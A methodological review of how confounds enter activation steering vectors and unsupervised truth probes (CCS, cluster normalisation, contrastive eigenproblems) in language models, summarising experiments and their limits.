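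Researchers sometimes rescale steering vectors to a fixed length before adding them to a model's activations, as Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues did when they compared baselines. Rescaled to a length of 10, the unmatched vector becomes roughly (−9.4, 3.1, 1.6) and the matched one (0, 8.9, 4.5). The matched vector then pushes the model almost three times as hard towards both longer text and praise. The ratio of the two hasn't changed, so a lower strength setting would undo both increases.

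**A trained model may rely more on a spurious signal.** Whether it does depends on how the model learns, which a formula for the differences can't determine. Edited pairs stop an untouched word like "horror" from predicting the label. But if the editors keep adding the same few words of praise, those words will predict the label very well, and a classifier may rely on them and neglect other signs of sentiment. Training on edited pairs has made some biases worse, and reward models can learn to favor certain styles from preference pairs, but one has to test a trained model to find out whether this has happened.

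### How far the comparison with text pairs goes

In twin studies, researchers don't assign schooling, so whatever made one twin leave school earlier may also have affected that twin's earnings. In an edited pair of reviews, the sentiment differs because someone asked an editor to change it. This rules out many of the hidden causes that can bias twin studies, though the editor may still change other things along with the sentiment.

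The factor 1 / (1 − ρ) doesn't apply to simple edited pairs. If positive reviews are coded as +1 and negative ones as −1, every pair has one of each, so the correlation between labels within pairs is −1. A confound in one review is related to the other review's label as strongly as to its own, but in the opposite direction, so Cov(a′, S) = −Cov(a, S). Substituting both values into the formula for the paired slope doubles the numerator and the denominator, so the paired bias equals the unpaired bias for the same texts. This is expected, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

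The bias can still be worse than in some other collection of texts. Reviews on the web range from very positive to very negative, while an editor who makes as few changes as possible may only turn mild disapproval into mild approval. If the edited pairs differ half as much in sentiment but just as much in length, the length difference doubles relative to the sentiment difference. As with siblings, the bias is worse because the target difference is small.

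Preference pairs resemble siblings more closely, because nobody sets the difference in quality between the two answers. If both come from the same language model, they may be about equally good while one is far longer than the other. They then differ more in the confound (length) than in the exposure (quality), and Frisell and colleagues found that pairing increases bias under this condition. Suppose the answers' quality has a correlation of 0.8 within pairs, and one answer's length is uncorrelated with the other's quality. In a linear regression of score on quality, the bias from length would be five times as large within pairs as across unrelated answers. Real reward models are not linear and learn from choices instead of quality ratings, so the exact factor may differ.

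Measurement error also affects the two kinds of text pair differently. If a tenth of an editor's changes fail to alter the sentiment, the average difference is a tenth too small, however alike the reviews are otherwise. But if a researcher compares score gaps with noisy quality ratings, and the answers are similarly good, the harsher formula applies. Ratings that are reliable enough for single answers may then be too unreliable for measuring the difference between them.

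A slope fitted to differences of varying size also gives the most weight to the pairs that differ most. *Generalizability and effect measure modification in sibling comparison studies* (Sjölander, Öberg and Frisell, 2022) gives an example without confounding in which the exposure helps in some families and hurts in others, with an average effect of zero. The paired estimate is 0.4 because siblings' exposures vary more in the families where the exposure helps. The same could happen with preference pairs if, for example, quality varies more among answers to coding questions than among answers to requests for advice, and also affects the score more for coding.

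A closer analogy to edited pairs is the cross-over trial, in which each patient takes both treatments, one after the other. Kristensen and colleagues show that sibling studies and cross-over trials share a weakness, because one sibling's exposure may affect the other, much as the first treatment may still be acting when the second begins. A language model that processes two texts separately, with its weights fixed, carries nothing over from one to the other, but a person who compares two answers side by side may judge the second by the standard of the first.

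## What besides the intended concept ends up in a steering vector?

A steering vector contains whatever differs consistently between the two sides of its pairs. With contrastive activation addition, the averaging method that Panickssery and colleagues introduced, this can include the answer letters and the question format as well as the intended behaviour. The vector can also change other behaviours.

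### How contrastive activation addition works

Panickssery and colleagues record the activations at the answer letter that ends each copy of a multiple-choice question. By then the model has processed the question and both options, so the activations can reflect the meaning of the chosen option as well as its letter. Averaging the differences in activations between paired copies over all the questions gives one vector for each layer.

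To steer the model, they multiply the vector by a strength m and add it at every token after the user's prompt. A negative m should suppress the behaviour. They tried every layer on 50 held-out questions, and layer 13 and its neighbours worked best in the smaller of their two models, Llama 2 7B Chat.

In the larger model, Llama 2 13B Chat, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with a multiplier of m = 1 and 0.45 with m = −1. The vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) didn't have the intended effect on this test, moving the probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.63 to 0.60. Panickssery and colleagues also removed the answer options and asked GPT-4 to rate the model's free-form answers. In these ratings, all seven behaviours moved in the intended direction. They used only small multipliers because large ones made the text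 worse.

### Why researchers randomise the answer letters

If the answer that shows the behaviour were always A, every difference would include the activation for "A" minus the activation for "B", and the vector would partly represent "answer A". It would also score well on new questions with the same arrangement, even if it contained nothing about the behaviour. Randomising which letter goes with that answer makes the letter differences mostly cancel in the average.

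When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the individual activations in two dimensions, those for answer A always separated from those for answer B. From about a third of the way through the layers, the activations also separated by behaviour. For refusal, the split by behaviour appeared abruptly between layers 9 and 10. The researchers took this kind of split as a sign that a data set captured the behaviour and not just the letters.

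Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested the method on 40 data sets with two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. They randomised the answer letters, and also "Yes" and "No" where those were the options. For each question they measured the matching answer's logit (the raw score a model gives a token before turning the scores into probabilities) minus the other answer's logit. They repeated this at seven multipliers of the vector from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope, which they called steerability, is positive if the vector works as intended.

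The slopes varied widely from question to question, which an average over the whole data set doesn't show. In several data sets, almost half the questions had negative slopes, so adding the vector made the intended answer less likely on those questions.

Part of the variation came from the letters, even though the training pairs were balanced. In the corrigibility data, the vector worked better when the corrigible answer was B. In a data set about self-awareness, it worked better when the matching answer was A. This may be because some of the letter signal survived the averaging, as its contributions in the two halves of the data were not exactly equal and opposite. Or the vector may affect different questions differently, an interaction that balancing can't remove. Correcting the model's general bias toward one letter wouldn't help either, since that shifts the line's starting point without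 changing its slope. In many data sets, letters and yes-or-no wording left most of the variation unexplained.

Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts, for example by adding an instruction to show more or less of the behaviour. The vectors usually still worked, but less well on average, and they transferred best between prompts on which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a drawback because steering is meant to make models do what they otherwise wouldn't.

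These 2024 results cover two older models and all come from multiple-choice questions. Later researchers have tested more directly whether a vector follows the answer's letter or its meaning, and compared multiple-choice results with free-text results.

### Freezing the vector and reassigning the letters

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built vectors using one fixed meaning for each letter, then froze the vectors and changed what the letters meant. Their main data set, NormBank, describes behaviours in context and labels each one taboo, normal or expected. For instance, cooking food on a boat is expected of the chef but taboo for the engineer. Paired examples share the setting and behaviour and differ only in context and label.

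When building the vectors, Gao and colleagues always used the letter A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They recorded the activation at the end of the prompt, just before the model produces a letter. The average difference between expected and taboo cases can therefore include the difference between being about to answer C and being about to answer A. Nothing in the design cancels this, because the letter and the label always change together.

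If the letters are reassigned so that A means expected, B means taboo and C means normal, the vector should raise the probability of A relative to B if it represents the move from taboo to expected, but C relative to A if it represents the old letters. Gao and colleagues measured both changes as differences in log-probability, subtracted the effect of random vectors of the same length, and averaged over four models and all three pairs of labels.

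| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Shift towards the old letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (as in training) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

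With the original assignment, the two explanations predict the same thing, so the 4.63 is consistent with both. In each of the other five rows, the shift towards the old letter is larger than the shift towards the intended meaning. In one of them it is 3.00, which multiplies the ratio between the two letters' probabilities by about 20, while the shift towards the intended meaning is slightly negative.

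The vectors still seem to contain some meaning. A vector that only raised the old target letter by 1.5 and lowered the old starting letter by 1.5 would score 3.00 for the letter and −1.5 for the meaning in the second row. The measured meaning score is well above that, at −0.33, which suggests that the vectors also push towards the meaning, though more weakly than towards the letter.

The models also differed in whether letter or meaning had the larger effect. Gao and colleagues ran a larger test with 108 conditions, varying the meanings, the order of the rows and the set of labels (A/B/C, X/Y/Z or 1/2/3). The vector for Mistral-7B shifted answers by 2.02 towards the old letter, or its counterpart in the new set, and by 0.35 towards the meaning. For Qwen2.5-7B, the shifts were 1.55 and 2.20. In all four models, the old letter had a larger effect than its old row on the page. Using X/Y/Z or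 1/2/3 weakened the letter effect without removing it, so the vectors contained information about position in the list of labels as well as about particular letters.

#### Where the letters are in the vector

For each model, Gao and colleagues identified between 4 and 16 directions along which small changes in the activation most affect the choice among A, B and C. They split the vector into the part that lies along these directions and the remainder. The first part kept 96.3 per cent of the shift towards the old letter with only 15.4 per cent of the squared norm, while the remainder, with 84.6 per cent of the squared norm, kept 1.0 per cent.

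Some concentration was expected because the directions were chosen for their influence on the letters. But random combinations of those directions with the same length had far less effect, so the steering vector's specific combination must also matter. Removing the vector's component along those directions didn't make it follow the meaning any better. Most of the vector's length contributed little to the score researchers would have used to judge it.

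The layer and position at which activations are read also matter. At half the model's depth, the vectors slightly favoured the meaning, but from about 60 per cent of the depth they favoured the old letter. Recording activations at the end of the scenario, before the question and the options, cut the letter effect by 98.3 per cent. This didn't produce a good vector for meaning, because the meaning effect was small and shrank as well.

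#### Evidence against a general letter effect

The result depends on the data set and the model. On Social Chemistry 101, where the labels are bad, ok and good, the average shift towards the meaning was positive under all five reassignments and always larger than the shift towards the old letter. This test used earlier layers for three of the four models, a different strength and pairs without a matched context, so it's hard to tell which of these made the difference. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the shift towards the old letter was larger than the shift towards the meaning for three models and smaller for Qwen under every reassignment.

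The letters also didn't have to be fixed in training. When Gao and colleagues averaged vectors built under all six letter assignments into one balanced vector, the letter's advantage over the meaning fell in every model, and on average it became a disadvantage (from 0.58 to −0.96). Nearly three quarters of the original vectors' apparent success disappeared, as the gain under the original assignment dropped from 4.62 to 1.26. When the model had to answer with the words "taboo", "normal" or "expected", the balanced vector did better than the original one (3.91 against 2.85). This is good evidence for counterbalancing, although Gao and colleagues tested the balanced vector mostly on the same six assignments used to build it.

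They also rebuilt Panickssery and colleagues' vectors for hallucination and refusal. When they swapped A and B in the test, the vectors kept between 94 and 110 per cent of their effect, so these vectors do not simply steer toward the letter A or B.

A vector can work on multiple-choice questions and still fail in free text. Gao and colleagues had three language models rate 918 free-form answers from 0 to 10, and the ratings agreed closely with those of people who didn't know which answers had been steered. The refusal vector had a large effect on multiple-choice questions but no detectable effect in free text (−0.13, 95 per cent interval −0.54 to 0.18). The sycophancy vector had no positive effect on multiple-choice questions, much as Panickssery and colleagues had found, but it raised sycophancy in free text by 1.11 points. The hallucination vector increased hallucination on both tests.

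### Vectors that depend on the format of the prompt

Besides letters, other parts of a question's format can end up in a vector. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied this with function vectors, which represent a task such as giving a word's opposite. A function vector is the sum of the outputs of the attention heads (small components within each layer) that do most to make the model perform the task, rather than a paired difference.

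One study used seven tasks, each in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice. A task's function vector from open-ended prompts was nearly perpendicular to its vector from multiple-choice prompts. Vectors for different tasks in the same type of format were very similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction.

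Opiełka and colleagues then selected heads whose outputs were similar for the same task regardless of format, and called the sum of those outputs a concept vector. The two methods chose almost entirely different heads, with no overlap between their top fives in any of the four models.

In one test, a prompt mixed examples of opposites with examples of translation into French and ended with the word "salty". Llama 3.1 70B tended to translate it. Adding the function vector for opposites taken from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The function vector from French prompts raised the probability of the beginnings of French words. The one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, presumably because the answers in those prompts began with one. The three concept vectors all raised the probability of "sweet", by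 49, 54 and 35 points.

Concept vectors generally had smaller effects when the test format matched the training format, but they transferred more consistently to new formats. If vectors are chosen by the size of their effect in the training format, the choice will therefore tend to favour those that contain format information. Gao and colleagues' balanced vector shows the same trade-off. It produced a smaller gain with the original letters and a larger one when the model answered in words.

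### Building better pairs

One remedy is to construct pairs with fewer unintended differences. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) automates this with clues like those in a word-guessing game. To steer a model from "treasury" to "bank", it pairs a prompt listing "money, finance, teller, account" with one listing "money, finance, bonds, reserve". The first two clues fit both words and should cancel, leaving the difference between a bank and a treasury.

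A language model writes 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, and four filters then remove about three quarters of them:

- The first rejects lists that contain the answer or a near-synonym, or that differ in length by more than two tokens.
- A language model then checks, among other things, that the shared clues really fit both words.
- The third requires that a simple classifier can tell the two sides apart from the activations.
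- The last merges near-duplicates.

The length limit directly addresses a known confound. The classifier test is weaker protection, because any consistent difference between the two sides, intended or not, would let a classifier tell them apart.

Wang and colleagues also used clues to build vectors for refusal and honesty, and compared them with contrastive activation addition on Llama-3.1-8B. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 2. The unrelated prompts were harmless requests and reasonable opinions, so refusing or disagreeing would be a mistake.

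| Method | Refusal, harmful requests | Refusal, unrelated prompts | Honesty, leading claims | Honesty, unrelated prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.36 | 0.58 | 1.24 | 0.62 |
| Word clues | 1.66 | 0.28 | 1.54 | 0.30 |

Both methods worked on the prompts that called for the behaviour, but contrastive activation addition affected the other prompts about twice as much. This doesn't show that the filters were responsible, because the clue vectors also differ in the content of their pairs, and each is an average over three contrasts (refusal is contrasted with complying, explaining and role-playing). Wang and colleagues describe their results on behaviour as preliminary.

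### Filtering the vector afterwards

Researchers have also tried to clean up vectors after building them, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns to write each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from many thousands. Many features seem to correspond to something a person can name. If researchers could write a steering vector as a sum of features, they could delete the irrelevant ones.

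Feeding a steering vector directly into a sparse autoencoder doesn't show what the vector contains. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) demonstrated this with a vector for corrigibility. Its two strongest features had values of 95.0 and 36.3, but the same features had values of 89.1 and 35.9 for a vector of all zeros. The autoencoder's built-in constants compensate for an offset common to ordinary activations. A steering vector lacks that offset, so the constants dominate the result, and lengthening the vector doesn't restore the offset.

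The autoencoders that Mayne and colleagues studied also allow only positive amounts of each feature, whereas a difference between two activations should contain negative amounts too. Of the features that were active on either side of the corrigibility pairs, 51.2 per cent were more active on the negative side. The autoencoder sets such features to zero and may instead activate an unrelated feature that points the opposite way. Mayne and colleagues suggested decomposing the two activations separately and then subtracting the results.

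Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, likewise applied the autoencoder before subtracting. They kept only the features whose average values differed most between the positive and negative examples, rebuilt the activations from those features, and took the average difference. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate for sycophancy rose from 16 per cent to between 20 and 26 per cent, depending on how many features they kept. For refusal, it fell from 34 per cent to between 26 and 32 per cent. Each figure comes from 50 prompts, so the largest gain for sycophancy, 10 percentage points, represents five prompts.

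A more basic limitation is that this kind of filter removes only features that differ little between the two sides, and averaging over many pairs already shrinks those. If the positive examples are always longer, a feature for length differs a great deal and passes the filter. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a variant that divides the difference between the two averages by the sum of the variances. A very regular confound ranks even higher by that score because its variance is low on both sides.

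To remove a consistent confound, one needs to know what a feature means as well as how much it differs. *Enhancing LLM Steering through Sparse Autoencoder-Based Vector Refinement* (2025) uses written explanations of the features for this purpose:

refined vector = a × original vector − b × irrelevant features + c × useful features

where a, b and c set the strength of each part. The result depends on how accurate the explanations are.

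In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) trained a small autoencoder on the differences, which avoids the missing-offset problem. They steered a model with each direction it found and had a language model describe the change. A vector for unsafe answers turned out to contain directions related to rejecting requests, nearly the opposite of its intended effect. Removing those directions changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. The unsafe and safe examples had different prompts, so the rejection directions may have come from the more harmful prompts rather than from the answers.

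It is unclear whether autoencoders improve steering overall. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared many methods on two Gemma models, with 500 concepts for each task, and found that autoencoders performed worse than plain average differences. In reply, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that autoencoders can beat simple baselines. A more recent overview in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) finds no clear advantage for them in comparable settings.

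### Side effects on other behaviours

Ong and colleagues measured how often steering one behaviour changes others. They listed 67 behaviours and had working vectors for 47 to 52 of them in each of three models. They steered each model with each of its vectors and had another language model score the answers for all 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50 per cent of the possible side effects were statistically significant, or roughly 22 to 33 per vector. The median side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while random vectors changed the scores by about 0.007.

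A single pattern, running from brief answers to elaborate ones with more initiative and explanation, accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in these effects. Length accounted for at most 19 per cent of the effects, so the judge was not reacting to length alone. In answers without steering, the main pattern explained only about a tenth of the variation.

Steering can have side effects even when the pairs contained no confound. A model steered to give shorter answers, for example, will usually explain less, even if the steering vector represents only brevity. To find out whether a confound caused a side effect, one would have to rebuild the vector from pairs matched on the unintended behaviour and see whether the side effect persists.

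Comparing vectors with each other predicts side effects poorly. Cosine similarity explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in side effects, and the best alternative measure explained 23 per cent. One reason is that similarity is symmetric, while side effects often aren't. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs like this.

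### Different vectors can have the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that even if a vector makes a model more polite, it may not represent politeness, because many different vectors would have the same effect.

Consider again a model whose activations have three numbers, for genre, sentiment and length. If its later layers ignore genre, then adding (0, 2, 1) and adding (5, 2, 1) produce exactly the same text. No test of the output could reveal which vector somebody had used. For the general case, write v for the steering vector, m for its strength and J for the matrix that gives the change in every output logit for a small change in each number of the activation. Then, approximately,

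new logits = old logits + m × Jv

Suppose a direction w has no effect on the later layers, so that Jw = 0. Then J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv, so v + w has the same effect as v. The same is true of v + 2w, v + 3w and so on, so there are infinitely many vectors that no behavioural test can distinguish.

The algebra is correct, but it assumes that some direction has no effect on the model's output. Nothing guarantees this, because a model has far more possible tokens than an activation has numbers. J also changes from prompt to prompt, so a direction that makes no difference on one prompt may matter on another. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated these directions from how activations vary across 200 prompts rather than from J, and they acknowledge that the two methods may give different directions.

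They also tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on five traits, such as formality and politeness. Adding a random direction perpendicular to the steering vector changed classifiers' scores of the output by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 they treated as negligible. They then compared the average-difference vector with the direction in which the activations varied most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.54, yet the scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. However, similar scores are only informative if both vectors clearly change the trait, because two vectors that do almost nothing would also produce similar scores.

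The vectors are not equivalent in their effect on the logits. In Qwen, the formality vector moved the logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. The second distance would be close to zero if the model ignored the perpendicular direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the logits further still. The perpendicular addition had only 0.67 to 0.73 times as much effect as this replacement in Qwen, and 0.47 to 0.68 times as much in Llama. A ratio of about 0.71 would be expected even if a model were equally sensitive to every direction, because two unrelated vectors of equal length are about 1.41 times that length apart. The Llama ratios are therefore better evidence of lower sensitivity to the perpendicular direction than the Qwen ratios.

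The experiments support a weaker claim than the proof does, namely that quite different vectors can get similar scores for a trait while changing the output in other ways. This still undermines inferences from a vector's effect on behaviour to its meaning. Gao and colleagues' results also weaken such inferences. The part of their vectors that made up 84.6 per cent of the squared norm had almost no effect on the choice of letter, so a researcher who looked only at that choice would learn almost nothing about most of the vector.

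Steering can still work when a vector contains more than the intended concept. Venkatesh and Kurapath call the limit "representational, not functional". Ong and colleagues found that at least 47 of their 67 vectors reliably changed the intended behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues found that adding a vector to a written instruction usually steered the model further than the instruction alone, with little loss on a broad test of knowledge. But steering may not be the best tool, since prompting outperformed every steering method in Wu and colleagues' comparison.

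A wider range of tests can also rule out some explanations. A vector for the letter C and a vector for "expected" behave alike on the original NormBank questions, but differently when the letters are reassigned. Tests that use answers in words, new formats or unrelated prompts each distinguish between further explanations, but only for confounds that somebody has thought to vary.

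## Is the signal in the average difference or in the variation around it?

A steering vector is the average difference across pairs, so it keeps what is constant and loses whatever points one way in half the pairs and the opposite way in the rest. Sometimes a researcher wants the part that is lost. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to use a model's activations to tell whether a statement is true. They did this without labels because human labels contain mistakes, and they did not rely on the model's own answers because those may repeat common misconceptions.

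Contrast-consistent search (CCS) marks each statement once as true and once as false. One of the two markings must be right, but CCS uses no labels showing which. It then removes the average difference between the two versions and looks for the signal in the variation that remains.

### A method that discards the average

Suppose each activation has three numbers: one for the topic, one for the marker at the end of the text ("True" or "False"), and one for whether that marker is right.

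| Statement | Marked "True" | Marked "False" | Difference | Difference minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats are mammals | (3, 2, 1) | (3, −2, −1) | (0, 4, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Grass is green | (1, 2, 1) | (1, −2, −1) | (0, 4, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |
| Cats are birds | (3, 2, −1) | (3, −2, 1) | (0, 4, −2) | (0, 0, −2) |
| Grass is purple | (1, 2, −1) | (1, −2, 1) | (0, 4, −2) | (0, 0, −2) |

The average difference is (0, 4, 0), which contains the marker and nothing about truth. Burns and colleagues remove it by subtracting each side's average from that side's activations, here (2, 2, 0) for "True" and (2, −2, 0) for "False". (They also rescale the activations, which matters less.) The sign of the last column then separates the true statements from the false ones.

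Someone who knew the labels could do this with a plain average. If they always subtracted the wrong marking from the right one, the last two differences would reverse to (0, −4, 2), and the average of all four would be (0, 0, 2). Contrastive activation addition cancels its answer letters in the same way. CCS is for cases where nobody knows which way to subtract. But it needs a mix of true and false statements, because if all four were true, the truth difference would be constant and disappear along with the marker.

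To find the direction that changes sign, CCS trains a probe, a small classifier that reads activations:

p(x) = σ(θ · x + b)

Here x is an activation after the side's average has been subtracted, and training chooses the weights θ and the constant b. Writing p⁺ for the probability the probe gives to the copy marked "True" and p⁻ for the other copy, the loss on one pair is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

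The first term, the consistency loss, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always outputs 0.5 also gets zero loss on this term, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalizes the probe unless one of the two probabilities is near zero.

In the example, the probe that always answers 0.5 has a loss of 0.25. A probe with a weight of 3 on the third number and none on the others gives about 0.95 to right markings and 0.05 to wrong ones, for a loss of about 0.002. Putting that weight on the topic instead gives both copies of a statement the same probability, and the loss is about 1.27. CCS therefore avoids shared properties like the topic. But it doesn't determine which of its two groups contains the true statements, since swapping them leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the better one.

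CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy over ten data sets and five models. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their general preference for one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and a classifier trained with labels gave 83.7 per cent. In one model, a preamble full of absurd answers lowered the accuracy of direct questioning from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent but did not lower that of CCS.

Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, using the first principal component of the centred differences, which is the direction along which they vary most. It scored 70.1 per cent, only about one point below CCS, although it does not require probabilities to add up to one.

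### Other properties that satisfy the loss

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the statements can pass CCS's consistency test, although the argument for CCS was that few properties besides truth would. For example, a probe can separate statements about cats from all others. If a statement is about cats, the probe gives 1 to the copy marked "True" and 0 to the other. For any other statement, it does the reverse. The two outputs always add up to one and one of them is always zero, so the loss is exactly zero, lower than that of the truth probe above.

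They also proved that one can turn any probe into another with the same loss and any predictions one chooses. Neither proof shows that training will find such a probe, or that it can be linear. It can't be linear if its inputs are the three numbers in the table, because none of them combines the topic with the marker. Experiments are needed to determine whether real activations contain such combinations.

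Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments mainly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and trained 50 probes per method from different random starting points. One experiment used film reviews, each followed by the label "positive" or "negative". The researchers added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS and the principal component identified the reviews' sentiment well without these words, but accuracy on sentiment fell to chance, 50 per cent, when they were added. The principal component separated Banana from Shed instead, and so did a substantial number of the CCS probes, with 100 per cent accuracy. A classifier trained with labels could still identify sentiment, so that information remained in the activations.

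Real reviews don't end in "banana", so another experiment used a person's opinion instead. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. The unsupervised methods mostly predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the label repeated the word Alice had used, rather than a representation of what she believes.

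In a subtler version, Alice gave no view on the text in question, but earlier examples showed her misclassifying texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then misclassified texts about companies but did well on other topics. The principal component mostly gave the right answer.

The effects varied between models and tasks. T5-FLAN-XXL, which had been trained to follow instructions, was less affected by the random words, though some CCS probes still picked them up. Alice's opinion clearly affected this model only when she repeated it several times, and her dislike of companies had no effect. Even in Chinchilla, the principal component still matched the right answer despite the random words when the task was to classify topics. What these methods find seems to depend on which feature varies most.

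### Why a word in both copies doesn't cancel

Subtraction fails to remove "banana" even though the word is in both members of its pair. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, attribute this to what would be an interaction in the additive model. The language model may represent the combination of the word and the marker as a separate feature.

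Suppose the cat statements end in "Banana" and the grass statements in "Shed", and give the activations a fourth number. It is 3 when "Banana" goes with "True" or "Shed" with "False", and −3 otherwise. The differences in the third and fourth numbers are now

(2, 6), (2, −6), (−2, 6), (−2, −6)

The third and fourth numbers both average zero, so subtracting the averages changes neither. But the fourth has a variance of 36 and the third only 4, so the principal component follows the fourth and sorts the statements by their last word. CCS can reach a low loss using either number, but it needs smaller weights to give confident answers with the fourth.

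A labelled average would have avoided this problem. If we reverse the differences for false statements, the fourth number is positive twice and negative twice, and the average is (2, 0). So the interaction misleads only a method that uses variation, and the marker misleads only one that averages.

Laurito and colleagues' remedy, cluster normalisation, first averages the two members of each pair instead of subtracting one from the other. This cancels what switches sign, such as the marker and its correctness, and keeps what the members share, such as the word "Banana". A clustering algorithm groups the pairs by these averages. Within each group, the method then subtracts each side's mean from that side's members. In the Banana group the fourth difference is always 6, so this step removes it. Truth remains as long as every group contains both true and false statements.

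They tested this on film reviews with the model Mistral-7B:

| Accuracy on sentiment | Random words | Alice's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 53% | 56% |
| CCS with cluster normalisation | 77% | 77% |
| First principal component | 51% | 68% |
| First principal component with cluster normalisation | 81% | 69% |
| Classifier trained with labels | 94% | 85% |

Laurito and colleagues found a milder problem with Alice than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Only a few CCS probes on Mistral-7B followed her opinion, though probes on other models often did. Laurito and colleagues also tried three models on the version with companies and couldn't reproduce the original result.

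Cluster normalisation didn't make the probes less sensitive to instructions. On a set of tricky factual claims, CCS was 66 per cent accurate with a plain prompt and 76 per cent accurate when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. With cluster normalisation, the figures were 65 and 76 per cent. If a probe's output depends on whose answers the prompt describes, it is hard to claim that the probe has found the model's own knowledge.

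### Large variation and opposite signs

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found why CCS and the principal component behave alike by training probes with only one of the two CCS loss terms. On five data sets where CCS works well, the confidence loss alone gave accuracies of 81 to 100 per cent. The consistency loss, which had motivated the method, gave only 60 to 70 per cent on its own.

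Consistency alone is too easy to achieve, because along a direction in which activations hardly vary, every probability is close to 0.5 and any two add up to about one. The confidence loss pushes the probe towards directions with high variance, where the principal component also lies. But the largest variation isn't necessarily the variation that switches sign within pairs. Schouten and Bloem therefore look for directions in which the differences vary more than the activations themselves do. Since the variance of a difference is the sum of the two sides' variances minus twice their covariance, this method finds the direction in which the two members of a pair are most strongly opposed. A topic shared by both members produces a positive covariance, so its direction scores badly however much the topic varies between pairs.

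Their tests on Llama-2-7B include real cases in which the first principal component captured a nuisance. One data set pairs statements that place a city in a country with their opposites. With activations read at the final full stop, the first principal component of the differences classified truth with 51 per cent accuracy and the second with 97 per cent. On Amazon reviews, the figures were 53 and 92 per cent. Schouten and Bloem's method found directions that were 99 and 93 per cent accurate on the two data sets. With activations read at the answer word, the first principal component also classified accurately, so the outcome depends on where one reads the activations as well as on the pairs.

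Schouten and Bloem's method can still find the wrong property. COPA, a test of common sense, asks the model to choose the more likely cause or effect of an event. The strongest direction picked the correct option only 53 per cent of the time. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme values and found that this direction tracked sentiment, because one option often described a nicer event than the other. A second direction picked the correct option 70 per cent of the time.

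Sentiment here differs between the members of a pair, and the sign of the difference varies from pair to pair, so subtracting the averages doesn't remove it. Cluster normalisation probably wouldn't remove it either, since it groups pairs by what their members share. Schouten and Bloem suggest checking how many directions stand out. Two did in COPA, which was a warning. A single strong direction is better but no guarantee, because the combination of "Banana" and "True" would also pass this check.

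### Three estimates from the same differences

Researchers who do have labels can also choose between an average, a principal component and a classifier when they build a steering vector. Take four pairs that differ by 2 in sentiment and by 1 in length, with the positive text longer in two of them:

(2, 1), (2, −1), (2, 1), (2, −1)

The average difference is (2, 0), which is pure sentiment. Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average, which leaves only the length differences, so the first principal component is pure length. This would be true even if the length differences were a hundredth as large. Im and Li point out that when all the differences are identical, the principal component doesn't exist, because nothing varies.

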